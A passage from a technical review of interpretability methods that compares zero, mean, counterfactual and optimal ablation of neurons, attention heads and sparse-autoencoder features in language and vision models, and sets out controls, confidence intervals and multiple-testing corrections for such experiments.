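It is tempting to conclude that Qin and colleagues rediscovered massive activations, but nobody has established that here. They cite Sun and colleagues without comparing the two sets of units, and they only suggest a possible link to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a great deal of attention despite having little relevant content. Several of their results fit the conjecture:

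- Their ranking measures how far an activation moves in absolute terms, which favours units with very large values.
- They found the same units for every text longer than about ten tokens, including passages in five languages.
- Fine-tuned and base versions of the same model collapsed when they zeroed the same units.
- The models tolerated having the units halved, and mostly needed them to be large.

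One result, however, suggests that the critical units aren't simply those with the largest activations. The paper also ranked units by activation size in three of the largest models, and zeroing up to 1,000 of the top units raised perplexity only modestly. If the critical units had the largest activations, this ranking should have found them quickly. But the paper doesn't explain how it averages activations across tokens for the ranking, so this result isn't conclusive.

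Mean ablation of the critical units would help test the zero-ablation result, but only with a separate average for each token position. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1,000 at the first token of a 30-token text and 0 everywhere else. Its average over all positions is about 33. Replacing every activation with that average would cut the first to about 3% of its size, well below the 30% at which both large models broke down, and raise the other 29 from 0 to 33. The model would probably collapse, and the researcher would take this to confirm the zero-ablation result. Using a separate average for each position would leave all 30 activations unchanged.

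A gentler constant doesn't always prevent a collapse. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, fixing the "keystone" neurons at their averages also made the model collapse, but those averages came from a badly matched reference set.

### The same neurons under three ablations

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* has the best comparison of methods for MLP neurons in the strict sense. Its main experiment used counterfactual ablation in six models, and an appendix repeats the experiment in one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, with mean and zero ablation.

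All three methods ablate the same neurons, the top 0.1% for each task, which is about 1,770 of the model's 1.77 million. Each cell gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks from the same domain, and then on tasks from other domains:

| Domain the neurons came from | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
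| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The claim that the domains use different neurons still holds. Under every method, a domain's neurons matter more for its own tasks than for others, and these differences were significant in permutation tests.

The comparison also addresses a weakness of the main experiment, in which a neuron could look specialised just because its activation didn't differ between another task's paired prompts. If this were common, zeroing the neurons should have greatly reduced accuracy in the other domains, but it fell by only 0.6 to 0.7 points.

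The size of the effect holds up less well. Averaged equally over the four domains, accuracy on a domain's own tasks falls by 18.3 points with counterfactual ablation, 4.5 with mean ablation and 5.0 with zero ablation. For physical reasoning, the fall is eight times as large with counterfactual ablation as with mean ablation. The researchers expected a difference, because a value from the partner prompt supports the wrong answer. The main results therefore show how strongly these neurons can push the model towards another answer, and that effect is larger than the loss when the neurons only stop distinguishing the two prompts.

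The selection of neurons also favours counterfactual ablation, because the researchers scored each neuron by its estimated effect under that method. Choosing the neurons with the largest effect under mean ablation would probably give a different set, and mean-ablating that set might do more damage than mean-ablating this one. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether these particular neurons are specialised, but not of how much each domain depends on its most important neurons.

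Accuracy may also understate the damage. The appendix doesn't report logit differences, so a 1.8-point fall in physical reasoning could mean that the neurons matter little, or that the model favored the right answers strongly enough that the damage rarely changed its choice.

Zero and mean ablation rank the domains differently. Someone who used only zero ablation would conclude that language tasks depend most on their own neurons, with a fall of 8.5 points against 6.2 for formal reasoning. With either of the other methods, formal reasoning has the largest fall. Zero ablation does more harm than mean ablation for language and physical reasoning but less for formal and social reasoning, so it is not consistently the harsher choice for MLP neurons. This fits the mixed results that Morcos and colleagues and Pochinkov and colleagues obtained with other units.

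How sharp the separation appears also depends on the method. When language neurons are ablated, performance falls 49 times as much on language tasks as on other tasks with counterfactual ablation, but about 10 times as much with mean ablation and 12 times with zero ablation. These ratios are sensitive to small changes because the falls on other tasks are very small. With counterfactual ablation, if the fall on other tasks were 0.6 points instead of 0.4, the ratio would be 33 instead of 49.

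For social reasoning, the gentler tests give clearer evidence. Counterfactual ablation of social neurons lowers accuracy on social tasks by 5.6 points, compared with 3.3 for neurons from other domains, but the difference isn't significant (p = 0.066). The differences are small but significant with mean ablation (1.9 points versus 1.0) and zero ablation (1.5 versus 0.8).

The number of neurons matters at least as much as these choices. With counterfactual ablation in the same model, accuracy fell as follows when the researchers ablated larger groups, averaged over the domains:

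| Share of neurons ablated | Fall on the same domain | Fall on other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

In the study's most vivid example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band would change if left in a hot car. When they zeroed language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they zeroed physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote fluently but reached wrong conclusions. However, they zeroed 5% of the neurons here, 50 times as many as in the main experiment, and groups this large were much less selective under counterfactual ablation. One answer to one question also can't show how often the pattern occurs.

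### Task circuits under zero and mean ablation

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares zero and mean ablation across more models, using five with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, name completion and science questions. For each task, the researchers scored every unit on 1,000 examples and kept the units that were in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They did this separately for MLP neurons and for larger components (whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks).

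They used two scoring methods. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) uses the slope of the output at several points between two prompts to estimate the effect of swapping a unit's activation. Relevance patching (RelP) makes a similar estimate but changes the rules for tracing the output back through the network.

The researchers then ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. For mean ablation, they averaged activations at each token position over altered prompts from the task they were testing. Their first measure, necessity, is how much more accuracy falls than when they ablate a random group of the same size and type, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. Their second, the specificity gap, is how many more points of accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

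| Units and scoring method | Necessity, zero → mean | Specificity gap, zero → mean |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 → 0.49 | 29.4 → 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 → 0.45 | 26.8 → 30.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 → 0.59 | 0.7 → 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 → 0.14 | 5.4 → 6.9 |

Both ablations support the main conclusion that circuits made of neurons are fairly specific to their task, while circuits made of larger components are not. For neurons chosen by EAP-IG, the specificity is clearer under mean ablation, which widens the gap in all five models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gap rises from 19.9 to 32.2 points.

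The reference inputs may explain the increase. The averages come from altered prompts for the task being tested, so they preserve the task's format and anything the neurons contribute equally on every prompt. Replacing the activations of another task's neurons with these averages therefore removes little that the tested task needs. Zeroing the same neurons also removes their constant contributions, which could harm any task. If so, zero ablation understated a real difference here, whereas the usual criticism is that it creates false ones.

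Similar averages can hide differences in individual cases. The researchers compared the accuracy drops under the two ablations for all 180 combinations of model, ablated circuit and test task. The correlation between the drops was 0.97 for larger components. For neurons it was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP, so with RelP about a third of the variation under one ablation isn't predictable from the other. The necessity of the RelP neurons in Llama-3.2-3B Instruct fell from 0.49 to 0.36 under mean ablation. The average across models, 0.45, partly hides this drop.

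For stricter circuits, whose neurons had to recur on at least 75% of examples, the correlations rose above 0.9. This doesn't necessarily mean the stricter circuits are better, because they contain far fewer neurons and ablating them has much less effect. Two ablations that both barely affect most tasks will naturally give similar results.

The scoring method made a bigger difference than the ablation. Among larger components, EAP-IG circuits had a necessity of 0.56 and RelP circuits only 0.11, while switching from zero to mean ablation changed either figure by 0.03. Among neurons, the two methods produced circuits with almost the same necessity, but only 16% of all the neurons in the two circuits were in both. Two largely different sets of neurons can evidently pass the same test on the same task. Passing it under a second ablation confirms that a set matters, but not that it is the only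 set or the right one.

This stability is compatible with Miller and colleagues' 2024 warning that a circuit's score depends heavily on the ablation method, because the two studies ablated different parts of the model. In their tests of attention heads and connections, Miller and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, so replacement values filled most of the model and any fault in them had a large effect. The newer study ablated only the circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, an average EAP-IG neuron circuit has 2,242 of the model's 239,616 neurons, or just under 1%.

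The agreement also covers only zero and mean ablation. In Qwen2.5-32B, counterfactual values can have several times the effect of zero or the mean. Both studies ablate groups of hundreds or thousands of neurons, so neither tests a single named neuron.

### Units for which zero is a normal value

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also tests sparse autoencoder features, for which zero is a less questionable replacement value. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are exactly zero on any given token. Setting a feature to zero gives it the value it has whenever it is absent.

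They applied this to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, leaving unchanged the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The resulting circuits had about 226 features each, a tenth the size of the neuron circuits. The specificity gap, measured this time as a share of the intact model's accuracy, was 28.3% for features and 29.7% for neurons. The specificity of neuron circuits in this model is therefore unlikely to be merely a side effect of setting neurons to values they rarely take.

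The name-completion task shows what such circuits can miss. Zeroing the 256 features that recurred on at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing the highest-scoring features on each example lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. Ablating the neuron circuit for this task was equally harmless, perhaps for the same reason, since on a typical task the recurring neurons make up only about 4% of those that score highly on any one example.

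## How to run a comparison and read agreement or disagreement

A comparison of two interventions is informative only if nothing changes except the replacement value. Published comparisons often change more. In the Qwen2.5-32B experiment from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, for example, the choice of neurons already favoured counterfactual ablation. A cleaner comparison has six steps:

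1. Write down the claim, the readout and the kind of prompt the claim covers.
2. Choose the neurons on one set of prompts, compute averages or train constants on a second set, and measure effects on a third.
3. Check that the code changes the chosen activation and nothing else.
4. Apply every intervention to the same neurons, at the same tokens of the same prompts, and record how far it moves the activations.
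5. Repeat each intervention on matched controls, which are comparable neurons that the claim doesn't name.
6. Report each effect with an interval, and the effect on a second task beside it.

### Stating the claim and choosing the neurons

Consider a hypothetical claim that neuron 412 in layer 20 encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and that the model uses this information to choose between "is" and "are". The readout for this claim is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the incorrect one. Fixing the readout in advance stops a researcher from trying five and reporting only the one that changed. If zeroing the neuron ruins the model's output on both singular and plural sentences, the model depends on the neuron, but may not be using it to tell singular from plural.

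Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the result of any such experiment as an average:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim \mathcal{D},\; I\sim \Pi}\big[Y(X,I)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. Zero ablation and mean ablation are different choices of $\Pi$, so they estimate different quantities. One of Asiaee's experiments tested whether a compressed version of a small digit classifier gave the same answers as the original after both had some hidden values swapped between images. The two agreed 99.0% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%, so the compressed network has no single fidelity that holds for every $\Pi$.

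Choosing neurons on one set of prompts and testing them on another guards against mistaking noise for an effect. Suppose 10,000 neurons have no effect, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1 logits. The largest measured effect will still be about 0.39 logits by chance. On new prompts, that neuron's measured effect will average zero.

The record of how far each activation moved matters because a large move can do more than scale up the effect of a small one. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a study of interventions that succeed for the wrong reason, reports from earlier work that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and inserted activations.

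### An audit of attention-head ablation

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows what several of these steps can catch. Huang zeroes each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn and measures the effect on a copying task. The model reads four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should then produce the fourth.

The first problem was that a program Huang audited ablated heads at the wrong step. GPT-2 lays the outputs of a layer's twelve heads end to end in one vector, then multiplies that vector by a matrix that mixes them. The program zeroed a head-sized slice of the vector after the mixing, which removed a little of every head's output instead of all of one head's. Zeroing the slice before the mixing ablates one head, as intended. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists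 of the five most important heads did not overlap.

The second problem was using accuracy as the measure. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so ablating a head could make the right answer much less likely without changing the score. On a second task, adding two numbers, the model got every prompt wrong, so no ablation could lower the score. The log-probability of the right answer could still change in both cases, and Huang used it from then on.

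Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the 200 copying prompts and tested them on the other half. The controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen five. If $k$ of $B$ control sets do at least as well as the chosen set, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

No control set matched the chosen heads, so $p$ is 1/1001, or about 0.001. Huang then repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the same model. Effects are falls in log-probability, in nats:

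| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads, new prompts | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, average | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Heads from the same layers, average | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Rank correlation between the two halves, all heads | 0.974 | 0.957 |
| Effect on copying minus effect on addition | 0.139 (p = 0.078) | 0.492 (p = 0.001) |

The rank correlation of 0.974 means that the order of the heads hardly depends on which prompts Huang used. The order could still be wrong, because both halves used zero ablation and any distortion caused by zeroing would affect both. Huang names mean ablation and resampling as checks the study did not run.

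The last row is the weakest result for GPT-2 small. Ablating the chosen heads also worsened performance on addition by 0.273 nats, so about two-thirds of their effect on copying could be general disruption. Huang repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result. The difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The heads matter for copying, but this evidence doesn't show that they are specific to it.

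### From 144 heads to hundreds of thousands of neurons

The slicing error has an exact counterpart in MLPs. A researcher who zeroes entry 412 of the MLP's output, when the claim concerns hidden neuron 412, removes a little of every neuron's contribution. The researcher can catch this error by checking that zeroing neuron $j$ changes the MLP's output by exactly $-a_j w_j$. In a gated MLP, the code must intervene after the multiplication by the gate. Held-out prompts and a continuous readout apply unchanged to neurons.

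Huang's controls needed almost no extra computation, because each was an average of single-head effects that the study had already measured. But when neurons are ablated together, the joint effect of every control group needs its own run. If nearly all neurons have effects close to zero, a rank correlation over all of them mostly compares noise with noise. It is more useful to check how many of the top 100 neurons on one half of the prompts are also in the top 100 on the other half.

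Matching by layer is also too loose for neurons. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on every prompt and its neighbour is usually silent. Zero ablation changes the first neuron's activation by 10 and barely changes the second's, so the neighbour is a poor control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* matches its random groups on size and component type, so groups of MLP neurons are matched only on size. A stricter match would also cover the average and spread of the neurons' activations, how often they fire and the length of their output vectors. It shouldn't cover their estimated effect on the answer, because that would remove the difference being tested.

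Another control keeps the same component but changes the direction of the disturbance. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, mean-ablated whole blocks of image classifiers and compared the damage with that from a shuffled disturbance. For a neuron, the control would add the same multiple of $w_j$ as mean ablation, but with the entries of $w_j$ shuffled. The two disturbances have the same size and enter at the same place. If they do equal harm, the network may simply be sensitive to disturbances of that size at that place.

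In the smallest MambaVision model, which combines attention with Mamba, another kind of sequence layer, real and shuffled disturbances did almost the same damage. The difference averaged 0.016 percentage points of accuracy over twelve blocks. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, the real disturbance reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the control can detect a difference.

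Shuffling is also flawed, because it can put large values into coordinates that are normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled disturbance caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real one. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried flipping the signs of random coordinates, which keeps every coordinate's magnitude. Estimates from a single random draw were unreliable too. For one block of a third model, Swin-T, the estimated difference was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with ten.

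### Intervals and the problem of many tests

For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval without any assumption about the shape of the data. With $n$ independent prompts, the 95% interval extends

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

on each side of the average. A margin of 0.05 takes 738 prompts, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400. Logit differences have no fixed limits, so they need another method, such as recomputing the average on many random resamples of the prompts (a bootstrap).

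This interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance. Someone who checks after every hundred prompts and stops at the first good result will too often find effects that aren't real. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the researcher looks. The simplest kind gives wide intervals, but a version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in these experiments.

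Researchers should run both interventions on the same prompts and average the per-prompt differences. Hard prompts then affect both interventions, so the effect of difficulty largely cancels. Whether the interventions appear to differ can still depend on how the interval is calculated. Asiaee compared two ways of compressing the digit classifier and estimated a difference of −0.033. The simple method of calculating the interval gave a margin of ±0.067, so the interval included zero, while the adaptive method gave ±0.016, which excluded zero.

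The number of neurons is a bigger obstacle. Testing all of Gemma-2-2B's roughly 240,000 neurons at the usual 5% level would produce about 12,000 false positives if none had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0000002. A comparison with 1,000 control draws cannot give a p-value below 0.001, so no result could pass this correction if more than 50 neurons were tested. The practical solution is to screen neurons on one set of prompts and test a short list on another. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, calls for better statistical methods for screening thousands of neurons.

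A control can also repeat the search. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) permutes the labels within matched pairs of prompts and reruns the selection with the same shortlist sizes and thresholds. If the real result beats all of 99 reruns, $p$ is 0.01. If there are fewer than eight distinct pairs for either selection or evaluation, the paper records the claim as untestable. It also warns that a significant result doesn't prove the mechanism is the only one.

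*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the whole interpretability method on networks with randomised weights or otherwise scrambled computations. An explanation should fit the real network better than it fits these. This comparison tests the method for finding neurons, while a comparison with matched neurons tests the particular neurons it found.

### Comparing sign, rank, relative size and specificity

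Effects in logits or nats look comparable across methods because they share a unit. The following invented numbers show why they aren't. Three sets of neurons, and a collection of matched random sets, raise the loss by these amounts:

| Neurons | Zero ablation (nats) | Mean ablation (nats) | Multiple of controls, zero | Multiple of controls, mean | Average of the two effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
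| Set A | 2.00 | 0.20 | 20 | 20 | 1.10 |
| Set B | 0.90 | 0.02 | 9 | 2 | 0.46 |
| Set C | 0.30 | 0.12 | 3 | 12 | 0.21 |
| Matched random sets | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.055 |

Set A's effect is ten times smaller under mean ablation, but set A still ranks first and does 20 times as much harm as the controls under both methods. The evidence that set A is unusual is therefore equally good under both. Sets B and C swap ranks, which is a real disagreement about what those neurons do.

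The averages in the last column hide that disagreement. B's average is well above C's because the larger numbers from zero ablation dominate, even though mean-ablating C does six times as much harm as mean-ablating B. In Asiaee's terms, the average is the effect of choosing between zero and the mean by coin toss on each run, which nobody has a reason to want.

Ratios are misleading when the controls have almost no effect, because dividing by a number like 0.001 makes even a small effect look large. It is then safer to report the share of control sets that do at least as much harm as the tested set.

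Kousar and Zia found that mean ablation and resampling ranked the twelve blocks of the smallest MambaVision model almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. But mean ablation lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, while resampling lowered it by 0.18 points more than that. They expected the larger drop because resampling uses a value from another image, which typically lies about $\sqrt 2$ times as far from the current value as the mean does.

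The sign of an effect is worth checking separately because it can depend on the readout as well as the intervention. Ablating one attention block in that model lowered accuracy but raised the average probability of the right class, so a researcher using only one of these readouts would have had no reason to doubt the sign.

Testing specificity requires applying the same intervention to a second task and running the controls on both tasks. The comparison is between how much more the chosen neurons affect the first task than the second and the same difference for the controls. Huang used addition as the second task.

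### Patterns of results

A pattern across methods usually has more than one explanation, and the next experiment should be one that separates them.

| Pattern | Possible readings | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Large under zero, none under the mean | The neuron is nearly constant, or the reference prompts all share the feature and the average preserves it | Resample from prompts that lack the feature |
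| Large under the mean, small under the optimal constant | The mean misleads later layers, or the trained constant overfits or favours a common answer | Try a range of constants on new prompts with balanced answers |
| Large under all methods | The model uses the neuron's information, or any disturbance there does harm | Add a shuffled disturbance of the same size, and run a second task |
| None singly, large jointly | The neurons duplicate one another, or the joint replacement creates an impossible combination | Ablate each neuron with the others already ablated, and compare random groups of the same size |
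| Large under noise, small under the mean | The noise exceeds the neuron's normal spread, or later layers are sensitive to a neuron that carries little information | Repeat at several noise levels, in units of the neuron's own spread |
| Large under a counterfactual swap, small under the mean | The partner's value pushes the model towards the other answer, but the model copes when the neuron stops distinguishing the prompts | Insert values from unrelated prompts |

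When joint damage exceeds the sum of the single effects, the comparison needs particularly careful controls, because random disturbances also produce this pattern, especially if they point the same way. When Kousar and Zia ablated all the attention blocks of one MambaVision model together, the damage was 8.4 times the sum of the single effects. As a control, they shuffled all the blocks of a stage in the same order, which preserves the alignment between their disturbances. This gave ratios of only 1.4 to 2.5 across models and block types, so the real blocks did carry something jointly. For most of the neighbouring pairs they tested this way, however, the control explained nearly all of the extra damage.

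### When a mild intervention has no effect

An intervention that shows no effect may have been too weak, as it was when the Colosseum neuron's average came only from prompts about Rome. Applying the same method to a neuron with a known effect shows whether the experiment could have detected one.

Redundancy can hide a neuron's effect whichever replacement value is used. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested methods for finding GPT-2 small's backup name mover heads. It scored each method's ranking by the probability that a true backup head ranks above a non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with means, 0.69 with resampled values and 0.70 with Gaussian noise of matching mean and spread. Ranking heads by their effect when other heads were already ablated scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with the same four replacements. Using a replacement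 other than zeros helped a little, but ablating other heads first helped much more.

An insensitive readout is the easiest of these problems to miss. Accuracy can stay near 100% even as the model becomes less confident, as on Huang's copying task. Accuracy is also insensitive when it starts near chance, because ablation can't lower it much further. Gemma-2-2B gets 51% on the true-or-false logic questions in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, so the near-zero necessity of its circuits there is uninformative.

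Even with a good readout, a difference may fail to reach statistical significance only because there were too few prompts. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any effect is negligible. The researcher picks the largest effect that would be too small to matter, and claims "no effect" only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Kousar and Zia chose a margin of 0.10 percentage points. For the smallest MambaVision model, their 90% interval for the difference between real and shuffled damage ran from −0.044 to 0.016, which is within that margin.

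The margin for agreement has to suit the size of the damage. In the largest model, disrupting a typical block does only 0.11 points of damage, so nearly any difference would fall within a margin of 0.10. As a share of the damage, the differences were similar in the smallest MambaVision (20%) and Swin-T (24%).

### Whether the methods should agree

A finding may be trustworthy even if not every intervention confirms it, because some interventions test different things and can disagree without either being wrong. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simplified model in which several components add up to a decision. Swapping any one component's value can reverse the decision even though deleting any one component doesn't.

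Suppose two neurons each contribute −0.5 on a prompt, and the model answers "no" because the sum is negative. On the partner prompt, each contributes +1. Deleting one neuron leaves −0.5, so the answer is still "no". Replacing its value with the one from the partner prompt instead brings the sum to +0.5, and the answer becomes "yes". So changing either neuron alone can be enough to change the answer, even though neither is necessary for the original "no".

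Part of that disagreement comes from looking only at the answer. Deletion shifts the sum by 0.5 and the swap shifts it by 1.5, both in the same direction. But the two tests can still disagree when the output measured is continuous. For example, a neuron with the same large value on both prompts has a large effect when deleted and none when swapped.

*Beyond Importance* (2026) uses the difference between two interventions as evidence. It subtracts the effect of deleting a component from the effect of swapping its content between prompts. A positive difference suggests that the component carries content specific to the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the difference was positive for the paper's two main groups of components whether deletion used zeros or means, although its size depended on the method. Requiring the swap and the deletion to agree would have discarded this information.

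The objection is weaker when comparing zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation. All four are total ablations, so by Li and Janson's argument any difference in their ablation loss gaps comes from the replacement values. A majority vote among these methods is the wrong way to test whether the model uses the information a neuron carries. Suppose zero, mean and resample ablation do great harm, but optimal ablation, with a constant trained on separate prompts, leaves the behaviour intact on new ones, including the rare cases. The model can then do without that neuron's information on the new prompts. Other neurons may carry the same information, which is a reason to ablate them together with this one before concluding that the information doesn't matter.
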